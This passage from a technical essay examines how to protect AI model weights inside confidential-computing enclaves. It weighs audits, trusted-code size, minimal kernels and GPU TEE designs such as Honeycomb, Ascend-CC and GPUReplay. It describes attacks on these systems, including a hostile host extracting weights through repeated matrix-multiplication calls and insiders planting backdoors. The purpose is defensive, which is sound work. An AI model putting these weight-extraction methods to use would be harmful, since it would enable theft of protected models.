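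Public scrutiny of these layers partly makes up for the auditors not examining them, as supporters would argue, but much of it assumed a different attacker. Operating systems normally trust the machine they run on, so for most users it is not a flaw if the kernel accepts the host's description of the hardware. Inside a CVM the host may be hostile, and the same behaviour was one of the eight high-severity findings. Hess and colleagues warn that a malicious host can also trigger memory bugs in guest drivers much more easily than other attackers. Public severity ratings have the same weakness. Meta's policy requires fixes for known flaws that score 4 or more out of 10 on a common scale, but the auditors point out that ordinary vulnerability programmes may give low priority to leaks through timing or shared hardware, to which CVMs are unusually sensitive. Meta kept a version of OpenSSL with a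 known flaw of this kind, citing the newer version's slower performance and the lack of a concrete way to exploit the flaw.

The audits were also concerned mainly with protecting users' messages, since the summarising model was Llama 3 8B, whose weights anyone can download. Many of the findings apply to secret weights too. For example, an enclave that doesn't verify its GPU would send weights to an impostor as readily as messages. But a reviewer who confirms that messages never reach a log has not checked whether someone could smuggle weights out through the model's answers.

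Planted flaws are where the audits offer the least reassurance. NCC Group did not consider in depth the risk that an insider might tamper with the build process, or that outside code might contain a hidden backdoor. Trail of Bits did consider malicious insiders, but it applied Meta's standard, under which malicious code may be present as long as someone is likely to discover it eventually. This standard makes some sense for a consumer service, where the prospect of exposure deters the company from cheating. It is much too weak for model weights, since an attacker needs to steal them only once and discovery afterwards doesn't bring them back. And when the audit began, the system didn't meet even this standard. The auditors thought that a single Meta engineer could have added malicious code that nobody, including Meta's own security staff, was likely ever to find. Meta has since required every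 program in the image to come either from version-controlled source code or from a recorded list of checksums. That makes a secret substitution harder, but it doesn't help reviewers to recognise a malicious change in source code that they have in front of them. (Experiments on human reviewers, covered later, test how often they manage this.)

### Whether unread code matters if it is isolated

The best answer to all this is that reviewers don't need to read code that can do no harm. If an attacker's input can't reach a component, or the component can't read the weights, or its output can't leave the system, then a flaw in it may not matter. Reviewers would then have to understand only the barriers, which are much smaller than the code they enclose.

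WhatsApp's system had barriers of this kind. According to Bakos Lang and colleagues, all traffic to and from a CVM was supposed to pass through one type of connection to the host, with no other network access. During the audit, Meta also began running the main service in a container, which restricts what a program can access in the rest of the guest. But NCC Group found network interfaces that left a gap in the first barrier, and Trail of Bits cautioned that containers don't block every route an attacker could use to escape into the CVM. Barriers therefore need auditing too, though these audits proved good at checking this sort of thing.

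Isolation is much harder for the layers that matter most. The GPU driver, CUDA, PyTorch and the inference server have to handle the weights, so no barrier can hide the weights from them. A barrier also can't keep hostile input away from the inference server, which has to process whatever users send. WhatsApp's system was more exposed because the CVMs running the models did not check who was connecting to them. NCC Group noted that a rogue program could take the orchestrator's place and attack the CVMs, and that the CVMs therefore had to be able to reject hostile requests. Their ability to do so depends on the serving software, including the outside code that neither team fully reviewed.

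For these layers, the only remaining safeguard is a limit on what leaves the enclave, and it has to hold even when the software inside is compromised. Google's list of permitted services doesn't meet that condition because, as Google's team acknowledged to Anderson and colleagues, a malicious program could ignore it. Approvers who keep the standard stack and leave most of it unread therefore need a limit enforced outside the enclave, where a compromised driver or inference server can't disable it.

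## The case for a smaller guest system and runtime

The auditors of WhatsApp's system spent about 175 person-days on it and still left the GPU driver, CUDA and most of the guest kernel unread. People who want a smaller stack take this as a sign that much of that code shouldn't have been in the enclave.

1. Secrecy depends on all the trusted code. An attacker needs only one usable flaw, and it can sit in a component that the service never needed.
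2. Reviewers' time is more or less fixed. A lab can trust only so many people to approve enclave images, so every extra line leaves less attention for the rest.
3. Inference needs few operating-system services. A model server has to receive encrypted data, allocate memory, run some threads and send commands to the GPU. It doesn't need user accounts, printing or a package manager.
4. Builders should therefore remove everything else, and reviewers can then read what is left.

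Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting from an empty image for the same reason. A typical image includes a ready-made base system, an interpreter such as Python and precompiled libraries. A bug in any of these, or a compromised supplier, could expose the weights.

The SL5 draft also supports a smaller guest system and runtime, since it calls for only the minimum necessary software. Thiergart and colleagues want Weight Enclaves to block every program that isn't on an approved list. The US government control they build on allows such a list to cover individual drivers, libraries and kernel functions.

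Removing code helps against planted flaws as well as honest mistakes, because the approvers no longer have to vouch for the people who wrote the removed code. It also makes it more realistic to read all the remaining code, which is necessary to confirm that it does only what it should. Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect that a well-designed enclave program could load many different models without frequent changes, so one careful review could remain valid for a long time.

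The third step is the weakest. A language model needs very little from an operating system, but NVIDIA's driver and CUDA libraries need much more, and NVIDIA's supported confidential guests run Linux. Several of the techniques below produce a much smaller system only by giving up use of the GPU.

### Linux images with most of the system removed

The least ambitious option keeps Linux but strips away most of what normally surrounds it. Kata Containers, an open-source project that runs containers inside small virtual machines, documents a build of this kind for NVIDIA GPUs. The build scripts first assemble an ordinary Ubuntu system, compile and sign NVIDIA's kernel modules, and install NVIDIA's packages. They then copy only the files that the guest needs into a new file system. The result is "distroless", meaning that it no longer contains a normal Linux distribution. Besides the Linux kernel,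 the guest has:

- NVIDIA's kernel modules, user-mode driver libraries and management tools;
- NVRC, a small NVIDIA program that starts the guest;
- the Kata agent, which launches containers;
- components that handle attestation and fetch secrets;
- a placeholder container, some supporting files, and BusyBox, a bundle of small Unix utilities.

NVRC replaces the usual start-up system. According to NVIDIA's *NVRC* documentation, it loads the GPU drivers, starts NVIDIA's background services, makes the root file system read-only, blocks any further kernel modules and hands control to the Kata agent. NVRC has seven direct dependencies. If anything goes wrong, it switches the virtual machine off, so reviewers have no recovery code to read. But it takes all its settings from the kernel's command line, so attestation has to cover that line too.

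This approach already works with datacentre GPUs. In May 2026, NVIDIA released version 1.0.0 of a supported stack, which its *Reference Implementations* describes as a distroless guest with Linux 6.18.5 that can use H100, H200 and B200 GPUs.

According to *Micro VM Guest Execution Environment for Confidential Containers*, a design document in NVIDIA's code repository, an attacker who breaks into the container should find no shell, compiler or package manager in the guest to help with the next step. The document marks the stripped file system and the signing of kernel modules as done, but system-call filters and several other defences are still open issues. BusyBox usually includes a shell, so a reviewer would need to check which of its commands the builder left in.

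The bigger limitation is that the stripped guest runs any Linux container unmodified, including one with several gigabytes of AI software. This makes the guest easy to adopt, but a container with vLLM adds its own Python, PyTorch, third-party packages and perhaps a shell to the TCB. Stripping the guest removes much of Ubuntu but doesn't make the application any smaller.

File sizes can also exaggerate how much code a builder has removed. The same design includes a step that compresses every program and library, which shrinks the file system by 30–50% without removing any code. An approver who compares two images in megabytes could mistake the compression for a smaller TCB.

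### Small kernels for confidential virtual machines

A stripped image still contains the Linux kernel, which a more ambitious builder would also replace. Kuvaiskii, Stavrakakis and colleagues (2024) describe a replacement kernel for CVMs that use TDX, Intel's CVM technology, in *Gramine-TDX*. They compared its size with that of three builds of Linux, counting only the lines that the compiler included. Firecracker, in the third row, is Amazon's software for running small virtual machines.

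| Kernel | Compiled lines | Kernel file | Places that read data from the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux 5.19 in Ubuntu 22.04 | 2,048,000 | 68 MB | 15,628 |
| Linux 5.19 hardened for TDX | 2,046,000 | 56 MB | 1,098 |
| Linux 6.1 for Firecracker | 1,067,000 | 27 MB | 911 |
| Gramine-TDX | 57,000 | 1.2 MB | 177 |

These counts are much more useful for planning a review than the 31.4 million lines in the whole Linux source tree. If reviewers had the 175 person-days of the two WhatsApp audits and spent them all reading, each would have to read about 11,700 lines per day to finish Ubuntu's kernel, or about 330 to finish Gramine-TDX.

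Gramine-TDX is a library operating system, which provides only the functions that one application needs. It stays small partly by leaving file storage and networking to the host. Because the host is untrusted, Gramine-TDX encrypts files before handing them over, and the application has to encrypt its own network traffic. About 40,000 of its lines of code come from the existing Gramine project and 17,000 are new. Kuvaiskii and colleagues estimate that only about 5,000 lines are potentially vulnerable to the host and need special analysis and hardening.

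They also give an example of harm from unneeded code. In the Heckler attack, a malicious host sends the guest an old type of interrupt that Linux keeps for compatibility. Linux handled the interrupt as a system call from a program, which the attacker could use to gain control of the guest. Linux developers have fixed the flaw. Gramine-TDX was never vulnerable because it ignores that interrupt.

The comparison also partly supports keeping Linux. The build hardened for TDX has almost as many lines as Ubuntu's, but 93% fewer places that read data from the host. These counts come from smatch, the analysis tool that also helped WhatsApp's auditors, which can miss some places and wrongly include others. Someone worried mainly about a hostile host can therefore get much of the benefit by hardening and configuring Linux. Configuration helps reviewers looking for planted flaws much less, because they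 still have two million lines to read.

Gramine-TDX can't run the standard inference stack because it supports only single-process applications and doesn't let them use a GPU. Gramine's developers labelled it experimental. Kuvaiskii and colleagues also treat everything inside the CVM as trusted, so they don't consider attackers who take over the application with a malformed request. For protecting weights, a kernel like this looks more useful in supporting roles that need no GPU, such as the key service that RAND's rules would put inside an enclave. Project Oak, the source of the boot firmware that Meta adopted, has a "restricted kernel" that also runs a single application.

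### Rust kernels with a small unsafe core

Another approach is to keep more of the operating system's features but limit how much of its code can corrupt memory. Rust is a programming language whose compiler rejects many programs that might misuse memory. Kernels must do some things the compiler can't check, such as setting up the processor's memory tables, and programmers put that code in blocks marked "unsafe". Peng, Tian and colleagues (2025) report in *Asterinas* that unsafe code is spread widely through other Rust kernels. Their own kernel, Asterinas, allows it only in a central framework, and everything else, including device drivers, is safe Rust that calls the framework.

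Asterinas, a Rust kernel, had 75,285 lines of source code, counting only lines that still had executable statements after the compiler had discarded unused code. Of these, 10,571, or 14%, were in the trusted part, compared with between 44% and 66% for three other Rust kernels. Asterinas supports more than 210 Linux system calls, enough to run unmodified web servers and databases at speeds comparable with Linux. LWN, a Linux news site, counted 368 system calls in Linux 6.7, so some are still unsupported.

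A small group might be able to read a core of about 10,000 lines, but Peng and colleagues count only the code trusted for memory safety. Keeping data secret depends on more code than that. Safe Rust can't overwrite another component's memory, but it can still send the wrong data to the wrong place. For example, the June 2026 release notes from Asterinas (2026) list a fix for a bug in the page cache (the kernel's temporary copies of file data) that had leaked uninitialised memory to programs. The fix is listed under the kernel's file-system code, not under the trusted framework. A reviewer protecting weights should therefore count all 75,000 lines, plus whatever the developers have added since.

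That is still a small number compared with Linux, and the restriction on unsafe code is valuable. Peng and colleagues cite an estimate that memory errors cause 60–70% of security flaws in system software written in C. But reading alone was not enough to check even the small core. The team built a tool that runs the framework's tests while checking Rust's memory rules, and it found several violations that they say they couldn't have caught by other methods, including a rare clash between two threads.

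Asterinas has been moving towards use in CVMs. Its June release was a step towards running as a guest for Kata Containers and the related Confidential Containers project. By then, its developers had tested more than 100 popular software packages on it. Asterinas gives Intel TDX second-tier support, which means basic functions work but the full test suite doesn't yet cover it. The June release also added debugger support, which the builder of a weight enclave would want to leave out.

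The new drivers in the release include one for fast disks but none for GPUs. Asterinas's compatibility with Linux doesn't help much, because it covers the system calls that applications make, and NVIDIA's kernel modules call functions inside the Linux kernel. Someone would have to rewrite the modules in safe Rust, or put a large body of C code into the trusted core and lose much of the benefit.

### Enclaves around a single process

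A designer can keep the existing operating system and try to stop it from reading the application. Intel's older SGX technology protects a single process this way, but it proved difficult to program, slow, and incompatible with much existing software. Researchers have also put protected processes inside AMD's CVMs, using the processor's privilege levels to keep the guest operating system out.

*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to GPUs. Its concern is administrators of Kubernetes, the software that many companies use to manage containers. These administrators can open a command line inside a running CVM and inspect it with full privileges. EnclaveX deals with this in four steps.

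1. The hardware measures the guest as it boots, including a special module in the guest kernel.
2. The module has the GPU attested, and a separate attestation service checks the reports from the CVM and the GPU.
3. The module takes a hash of the model-serving program and sends a signed report of it to the service.
4. The service gives the decryption keys only to that program, and only if its hash matches the owner's policy.

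The team also disabled the guest kernel's memory-dumping features, so an administrator inside the CVM can't use them to copy the program's memory. They ran NVIDIA's Triton server and TensorRT-LLM library without changes on an H200 GPU, at the same speed as in an ordinary CVM.

EnclaveX can drive a datacentre GPU, but it doesn't make the TCB much smaller. It relies on a module in the guest kernel to measure the program, and on that kernel to refuse memory dumps. An attacker who takes control of the kernel could probably get around both. The serving software and CUDA also still have to handle the weights. EnclaveX does protect against administrators, who would otherwise have easy access. SL5 addresses a similar risk by banning interactive coding in Weight Enclaves, and a stripped image with no shell makes that risk harder to exploit.

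### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The main large deployment of a purpose-built system is Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which runs AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple introduced it in 2024 in *Private Cloud Compute*, aiming to keep users' data from everyone else, including Apple's staff. Like WhatsApp's system, PCC protects users' requests rather than the model weights, but the problem of trusting the server's software is much the same.

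Apple originally controlled the whole stack, from the chips up. It cut down the operating system that its phones and computers share and left out remote shells and general-purpose debugging tools. Staff get a limited set of approved measurements instead of ordinary logs. Apple also wrote a new machine-learning stack in Swift for these servers.

Apple publishes the compiled software for its production releases so that researchers can inspect it, but has released source code for only some components. Outsiders have to reverse-engineer the rest, which is slower than reading source code and more likely to miss something subtle. Apple also commissioned an independent examination of its controls over PCC's provisioning system, but that tests whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the code is sound.

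In June 2026 Apple said in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it would run some new workloads on Google Cloud, the first time PCC would run outside Apple's own datacentres. The new servers use NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs in confidential computing mode. They also use Intel processors with TDX and Google's Titan security chip, according to CyberInsider's *Apple Intelligence expands to Google infrastructure with privacy safeguards*. Apple says it isn't relying on confidential virtual machines alone and treats the entire hardware and software stack as a trusted computing base that outsiders should be able to verify.

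Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* reports that PCC's core requirements have not changed, including keeping no user data after a request and giving nobody privileged access to a running server. The Apple news site Apfelpatient reports that Apple has promised public access to all PCC binaries on Google Cloud, and research tools that let outsiders examine live servers in a special mode. InfoQ (2026) described the rollout in July as a preview, with an updated security guide due later in the year. Apple's own servers still run alongside the new ones.

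PCC shows that a company can run a consumer AI service on servers without the usual administrative tools. It is weaker evidence that a lab could do the same with NVIDIA hardware, because Apple first did it with its own chips, operating system and machine-learning software. PCC's expansion to NVIDIA GPUs adds NVIDIA's closed GPU firmware to the TCB, and probably its driver and CUDA libraries as well. Apple can publish its own binaries, but that doesn't give outsiders the source code for these NVIDIA components.

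### Smaller inference engines

The techniques so far concern the system underneath the inference server, but PyTorch and vLLM are also much more general than a single service needs. PyTorch can train models as well as run them, and both support many kinds of models and hardware. A given language model repeats a short list of operations, mainly matrix multiplication, attention (which combines information from different words) and a few simpler steps.

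A program that does only the basic inference calculation can be tiny. Andrej Karpathy's llama2.c, from 2023, runs Llama 2 models in about 700 lines of C, which a person could read in an afternoon. It can't replace vLLM, however, because it runs on a CPU and handles one conversation at a time. A production engine also has to batch users' requests, manage GPU memory as conversations grow, recover from bad input and usually split the model across several GPUs.

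Larger engines such as llama.cpp replace PyTorch and Python with C and C++ code. On NVIDIA hardware, llama.cpp has many of its own GPU kernels, but it still calls NVIDIA's CUDA runtime and cuBLAS, and those call the user-mode driver. Developers can avoid cuBLAS by writing all the matrix multiplications themselves, but this takes specialised work and gives reviewers more GPU code to read. Replacing the CUDA runtime and driver is much harder.

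Small engines also conflict somewhat with the idea of a general loader that rarely changes, because the smallest engine supports only one model design. When the lab changes the design, its engineers have to change the engine and its reviewers have to approve it again. Supporting many designs avoids this but brings back some of the generality that made PyTorch large. A lab that serves a few closely related models is probably best placed to keep its engine small.

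### Subtracting layers from a standard image

Suppose a lab serves a language model with vLLM on an Ubuntu CVM with one H100. It wants a smaller image but has to keep NVIDIA's driver and CUDA libraries. The image might shrink as follows.

1. The engineers use the Kata build to remove Ubuntu's shells, package manager and unneeded services. The kernel still has about two million compiled lines, and the container with vLLM is unchanged.
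2. They turn off kernel features that the guest doesn't use. Firecracker's kernel suggests that this could remove about half the lines. A GPU guest would probably keep more than that, because NVIDIA's driver needs features that Firecracker's small machines can do without.
3. They replace vLLM, PyTorch and Python with a small engine written for their own models. This is a large saving, since PyTorch's main GPU library alone made up more than a fifth of the library files that Zhang and Ali-Eldin measured.
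4. They start the engine directly, without Kubernetes. That lets them drop the Kata agent and the placeholder container, though they have to replace some of the agent's work.

| Layer | After all four steps |
|---|---|
| Guest firmware | Stays |
| Linux kernel | Stays, with perhaps a million compiled lines |
| Ubuntu's programs and services | Gone, apart from a small start-up program |
| Attestation and encryption software | Stays |
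| NVIDIA's kernel modules and user-mode driver | Stay |
| CUDA runtime | Stays |
| cuBLAS and cuDNN | cuDNN can probably go; cuBLAS stays unless the engine has its own matrix multiplication |
| Python, PyTorch and vLLM | Gone, replaced by the small engine |
| GPU firmware | Stays |

In machines with several GPUs, the TCB also depends on the choice of chip. With H100 and H200 GPUs, the TCB includes the switches between them. Blackwell GPUs encrypt the traffic between them, which removes the switches from the TCB, according to Kata Containers.

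By this point the lab has removed most of the third-party packages and nearly all the tools that would help an intruder, but the approvers still couldn't read what remains. To get through a million-line kernel in 175 person-days, each of them would have to read about 5,700 lines a day, and they couldn't read the CUDA runtime, the user-mode driver or the GPU firmware at all without NVIDIA's source code. A kernel the size of Gramine-TDX would be small enough to read, but NVIDIA's driver doesn't run on it. As long as that driver stays in the guest, the lab has to keep a large Linux kernel underneath it and closed libraries on top.

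## Designs that take the GPU driver and host CPU out of the trusted part

A lab could drop the large Linux kernel if it no longer had to trust the GPU driver that runs on it. Researchers have built systems with this aim for an AMD gaming card, a Huawei AI chip and the small GPUs in phones and single-board computers. None of the three described below runs on an NVIDIA datacentre GPU, but they show which software a different design could remove and which it would only move elsewhere.

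### Why the driver is trusted today

On a confidential NVIDIA machine, the weights pass through the CVM in plaintext on their way to the GPU. Keeping that plaintext away from the driver would not be enough to protect the weights, because the driver also sets up the GPU's memory and helps load and launch GPU kernels. Even without access to the plaintext, a malicious driver could load a kernel that copies the weights into an output buffer. Wang and Oswald (2024) found in their survey of the field, *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, that most designs for GPU TEEs rely on a CPU TEE to protect the driver.

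The alternative that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe has a single TEE, on the accelerator (the GPU or other AI chip):

1. The accelerator sends the key service an attestation of its own identity and firmware. (It could also generate the key itself.)
2. The key service releases the key in a form that only the accelerator can open.
3. The host copies the encrypted weights and the encrypted request to the accelerator.
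4. The accelerator decrypts them in its private memory, runs the model, and encrypts the output before the host can read it.

Programs on the host only forward ciphertext, so they don't need to run in a TEE. An attacker who takes over the host's operating system can stop the service but can't read the weights.

Thiergart and colleagues require the accelerator to cut off the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting anything, and to finish encrypting the results before restoring access. The accelerator must also control this access itself, so that even a fully privileged host can't override it. They say NVIDIA's Blackwell chips don't meet this standard because the chips' memory isolation and code checks depend on a CPU TEE.

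### Honeycomb: checking GPU kernels before they run

Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Honeycomb*, kept the CPU TEE but tried to make the driver harmless by surrounding it with small checking programs. They used an AMD RX6900XT, a gaming card with 16 GB of memory, in a server whose processors support AMD's CVMs. It works like this:

1. The application runs in a CVM. A small security monitor, more privileged than the guest operating system, handles everything that passes between the application and the GPU.
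2. The GPU driver runs in a separate virtual machine on top of a second monitor. This monitor checks the driver's commands to the GPU and records which application owns each page of GPU memory.
3. When the application loads a GPU kernel, a validator analyses the compiled code. For each instruction that reads or writes memory, it works out the range of addresses that the instruction could touch.
4. The validator accepts the GPU kernel only if every access stays within permitted regions. If it can't work out a range in advance, the developer has to add a check that runs with the code.
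5. Before each launch, the first monitor confirms that the actual inputs satisfy the assumptions behind the analysis.

One example is a GPU kernel that fills an array with a number. It runs up to 128 blocks of 256 threads, and each thread writes 4 bytes, so the kernel writes at most 131,072 bytes. The validator can approve the kernel on the assumption that the array starts at least that far below the end of the permitted region. The monitor then only has to check the starting address at each launch, which takes little computation.

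The validator analyses compiled code, so it catches unsafe memory accesses even if a compiler bug introduced them. This removes another two million lines of AMD software from the TCB.

Mai and colleagues count about 82,000 lines of trusted code. The validator has 12,299, the two monitors and the driver's sandbox have about 19,200, and the rest is the Rust language runtime. They report that this TCB is 18 times smaller than the 1.5 million lines of Linux and AMD's kernel-mode driver. Adding AMD's user-mode libraries to the Linux side would raise the ratio to about 23. To finish in the 175 person-days that the two WhatsApp audits took, each reviewer would have to read about 470 lines a day, which is demanding but imaginable.

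Neural networks ran about as fast as on the ordinary stack. Running BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, took 2% longer, and training a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model took no longer. Across all 23 applications, speeds ranged from 11% faster to 27% slower. Copying data between the CPU and GPU slowed down more, peaking at 2.2 GB per second instead of 10.6, because one processor core had to do the encryption. Loading a large model would therefore be slow without further work.

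To build the monitor, the team had to model how the driver starts the GPU, which also helped them review the driver. They found five security bugs, which AMD's developers confirmed and which were fixed in Linux 5.19.

The prototype had several gaps. AMD had published no specification of the start-up sequence, so the team reconstructed it from a recording and the driver's source code. They had not yet switched on hardware isolation for the driver's virtual machine. They also trusted the GPU's firmware and did not address side channels, which are leaks through timing or power use.

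For a lab protecting weights, though, I'd put more emphasis on what the validator checks.

It confirms that one application's GPU kernels can't touch another application's memory, but not that a GPU kernel keeps the weights out of its own application's results, so code that copied them there could pass. The application's CVM also runs an ordinary Linux guest, which Mai and colleagues leave out of their count. A guest kernel can normally read its applications' memory, so a lab that decrypted weights in that guest would probably still have to trust it.

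### Ascend-CC: no trusted software on the host

*ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) removes the CPU TEE as well. Researchers from Huawei and ETH Zurich modified the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A, a datacentre chip for neural networks. The design needs no new hardware and treats everything on the host as hostile, including PyTorch and the driver.

The model owner prepares the model somewhere safe. It consists of weights and operators, which are small programs for steps such as matrix multiplication. The owner encrypts both and computes an authentication code over the operators in the order in which the model uses them. Only someone with the owner's key can compute a valid code. A request then goes as follows:

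1. The model owner and the user each agree on a secret key with the chip. The host carries their messages but can't learn the keys.
2. The host copies the encrypted model and request into the chip's memory. It also fills a queue with tasks, each of which contains the address of an operator and the addresses of its data.
3. The host tells the chip to start. The firmware first removes the host's access to the model, the request, the working memory and the queue.
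4. The firmware compares the operator addresses in the queue with a list that the user's software has authenticated. It then decrypts the operators and uses the owner's code to check their contents and order.
5. If everything matches, the firmware decrypts the weights and runs the model.
6. The firmware encrypts the result with the user's key, and only then lets the host copy it out.

The overhead is low because the chip decrypts the weights only once, then keeps them decrypted and inaccessible to the host between requests. Dhar and colleagues generally measured less than 0.1% for versions of Llama with 7 to 13 billion parameters. For GPT-Neo, with 125 million parameters, the overhead was 16% with very short inputs and 0.9% with inputs of about 2,000 tokens. They ran all these tests with one request at a time and one customer per chip, conditions very different from those of a busy service.

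Dhar and colleagues describe the TCB as "only the NPU itself", meaning the chip and its firmware. This accurately locates the trusted code but doesn't indicate its size. The firmware includes a small Linux kernel, a task scheduler, a memory manager and the encryption code, and the paper gives no line count for any of them.

The check on tasks may also have a gap. The authentication codes cover which operators run and in what order, but as the paper describes them, they don't cover the data addresses that the host puts in each task. The firmware refuses to copy out memory that holds the model or the request, but a reviewer would still need to find out whether a host working with a malicious user could point an approved operator at the weights and receive the result under the user's key. Dhar and colleagues analyze security informally and treat model theft by users as a separate problem.

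### GPUReplay: recording the driver's work in advance

The third system, *GPUReplay* (Park and Lin, 2021), runs the driver before deployment. Park and Lin observed that GPU software is complicated mainly because graphics programs are unpredictable. A game can send the GPU tens of thousands of different jobs in a minute, whereas a neural network repeats a short, fixed list of jobs.

1. Developers run the neural network once on a trusted machine with the full GPU software. A recorder in the driver logs every exchange with the GPU, including the control registers that the driver reads and writes, the GPU's interrupts, and the memory that holds commands and GPU kernels.
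2. On the target device, a small program called a replayer checks the recording, loads the saved memory and puts the new input in the right place.
3. The replayer repeats the recorded exchanges and compares the GPU's responses with the recorded ones. If they diverge, it resets the GPU and tries again.
4. It copies the result out of GPU memory.

For AlexNet, an image classifier, the recording on an Arm Mali GPU contained 45 jobs and about 8,500 register accesses. The replayer doesn't need to interpret most of them.

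The ordinary Mali software included a 45,000-line driver and a closed-source 48 MB runtime library, and ran beneath a machine-learning framework of up to 500,000 lines. The replayer that Park and Lin built for TrustZone, Arm's TEE, had only about 1,000 lines. A version for Broadcom's GPU that needed no operating system had 4,000 lines and took up 50 KB. In their tests, neural networks ran anywhere from 15% slower to 68% faster than on the full software.

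The TCB includes more than the replayer. In TrustZone, the replayer ran on a trusted operating system of about 300,000 lines. Users also have to trust the recording, and therefore the machine and GPU software that produced it. Replay puts the full driver out of reach of attackers on the target device, which helps a lot against honest mistakes but much less against planted flaws, because a saboteur could alter a GPU kernel before the developers record it. The replayer restricts which registers and memory a recording can use, but it doesn't check what the GPU kernels compute.

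Recordings normally work only on the GPU model and firmware they were made with, although Park and Lin patched some to run on related chips. *Safe and Practical GPU Acceleration in TrustZone* (2021) describes a later system that addresses this limit by running the GPU software on a cloud machine and having it control the user's own GPU. A recording also needs a fixed list of jobs. The 33 networks in the original tests had one, but a language-model server's batch and conversation lengths change at almost every step, so developers would probably need many recordings to cover the combinations.

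Park and Lin tested only GPUs built into the same chip as the CPU. They thought the method could extend to separate graphics cards, but expected more complex exchanges and much larger recordings.

| | Honeycomb | Ascend-CC | GPUReplay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | AMD RX6900XT and AMD CVMs | Huawei Ascend 910A | Arm Mali and Broadcom v3d |
| Main trusted software | Validator, two monitors, Rust runtime, GPU firmware | Chip firmware, including a Linux kernel | Replayer, any operating system under it, recordings and the machine that made them |
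| Reported size | About 82,000 lines, without firmware | None | About 1,000 lines in TrustZone, on a 300,000-line system |
| Language models tested | Up to 124 million parameters | Up to 13 billion parameters | None |
| Change in running time | 11% faster to 27% slower | Under 0.1% slower for Llama, up to 16% for GPT-Neo | 68% faster to 15% slower |

### Safe operations in an unsafe order

An untrusted host can misuse an approved operation even if its code is correct. Suppose reviewers have approved a matrix multiplication that normally multiplies a layer's weights by the previous layer's output. A hostile host could instead call it with a vector that has a 1 in one position and zeros everywhere else, which returns one column of the weight matrix. If the matrix has 8,192 columns, 8,192 such calls, each with the 1 in a different position, extract all of it.

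Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack. It matters much less in NVIDIA's current arrangement, because an attacker who controls the guest can already read the weights. But it becomes a central problem when a design tries to give the host only ciphertext.

They suggest two defences. The first is task-sequence verification, as in Ascend-CC, where firmware on the accelerator runs operations only in an approved order. As the matrix example shows, the firmware also has to check the data that each operation uses. The second is to allow only fused kernels, which combine many operations into one GPU kernel, and to verify that these can't leak data alone or together. The host then can't call the matrix multiplication separately.

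The draft notes that fused kernels would not need a chip vendor's cooperation but could mean more work for the lab. It leaves open whether either defence is feasible for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability research. Inference is probably the easiest case, since it repeats the same calculation. Interpretability researchers keep inventing new operations, and each one would need approval in combination with all the others.

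### Running a whole model as one GPU kernel

Engineers already build very large fused GPU kernels, called megakernels, for speed. *Ada-MK* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that producing one token with separate kernels can take thousands of launches, and that launching alone can take 14.6% of the running time.

*MPK* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automates the conversion of a whole model into a single GPU kernel. Its compiler divides each operation into tasks small enough for one of the GPU's processors and works out which tasks depend on the results of others. The kernel it generates contains all the tasks and its own scheduler. Some of the GPU's processors hand out tasks and the others carry them out, including the communication between GPUs. On five models and three generations of NVIDIA GPU, the generated kernels ran 1.0 to 1.7 times as fast as existing systems such as vLLM.

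*AutoMegaKernel* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) describes a smaller system that shows what a reviewer might face. The system generates a megakernel for models in the Llama family, with one launch per token. Its scheduler, loader, model importer and validator total about 2,700 lines, not counting the code for individual operations. The validator rejects schedules that could make tasks wait for each other forever or read data before it is ready. In a test of 7,160 schedules, it rejected all 6,091 unsafe ones. But it does not check for leaks, and Jaber and Jaber stress that it is not a formal proof. The largest real model they ran had 1.1 billion parameters, and their system was slower than NVIDIA's cuBLAS on the A100 and H100.

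A megakernel could remove a good deal from the guest:

- the parts of PyTorch that choose a GPU kernel for each operation;
- the CPU code in cuBLAS and similar libraries;
- all the separate GPU kernels, which a hostile host could otherwise combine.

Some of this code would be moved rather than eliminated. Cheng and colleagues built their compiler as an extension of PyTorch, so PyTorch could be removed from the enclave but would still help produce the code that runs there. Reviewers worried about planted flaws would have to inspect the compiler or its output. Scheduling also moves from the CPU to the GPU, where the megakernel has to do it correctly.

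The NVIDIA driver is still needed, because something on the CPU has to load the megakernel, give it the addresses of the weights and the request, and launch it. If hostile, that software can launch a different GPU kernel or supply the wrong addresses. The megakernel therefore protects the weights from the host only if the accelerator runs no other code and controls its own memory. Thiergart and colleagues require both, but labs can't add them to a closed chip by themselves, so the paper's suggestion that fusion avoids the need for vendors' help seems too optimistic.

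Some fast production engines use a megakernel for only part of the work. The speech-recognition system in *High-Throughput Serving of Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe with Regime-Aware Megakernels and Kernel Fusion* (2026) runs its speech encoder as a megakernel for small amounts of work, but switches to ordinary GPU kernels, some from NVIDIA's libraries, above 384 tokens per pass. Dong and colleagues use a megakernel to generate tokens in a commercial advertising system, but process the prompt with NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM. These mixed designs give the host several approved pieces to combine, so reviewers would again have to consider composition attacks.

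Labs may also lose some of the commercial reason to fuse everything into one kernel. *MegaOps* (2026) describes a framework that aims for the speed of megakernels while keeping separate GPU kernels, which are easier to write and change. A lab that wanted full fusion might then have to maintain it for security alone.

### Code that moves into firmware

A job moved from the driver to the accelerator's firmware is still in the TCB. The firmware has to isolate memory, check code, handle keys and encrypt data, and a flaw in any of these can expose the weights. Thiergart and colleagues point out that an attacker who can modify the firmware can switch off all the other protections.

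Firmware can also be harder to review than the driver it replaces. NVIDIA's kernel-mode drivers are open, but its firmware is closed, and outside researchers couldn't establish which of the GPU's processors handled attestation. A lab that moved from an open driver to closed firmware might have a smaller TCB but understand less of it. Wang and Oswald call it "difficult and unreasonable" to compare the security of two TEE designs by TCB size alone.

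The move can still be worthwhile because it shrinks the attack surface. If the inference server runs outside the TEE and handles only ciphertext, an attacker who takes it over can't read the plaintext. To read it, the attacker has to find a flaw in the commands that the firmware accepts from the host, and firmware that supports only inference could keep that list short.

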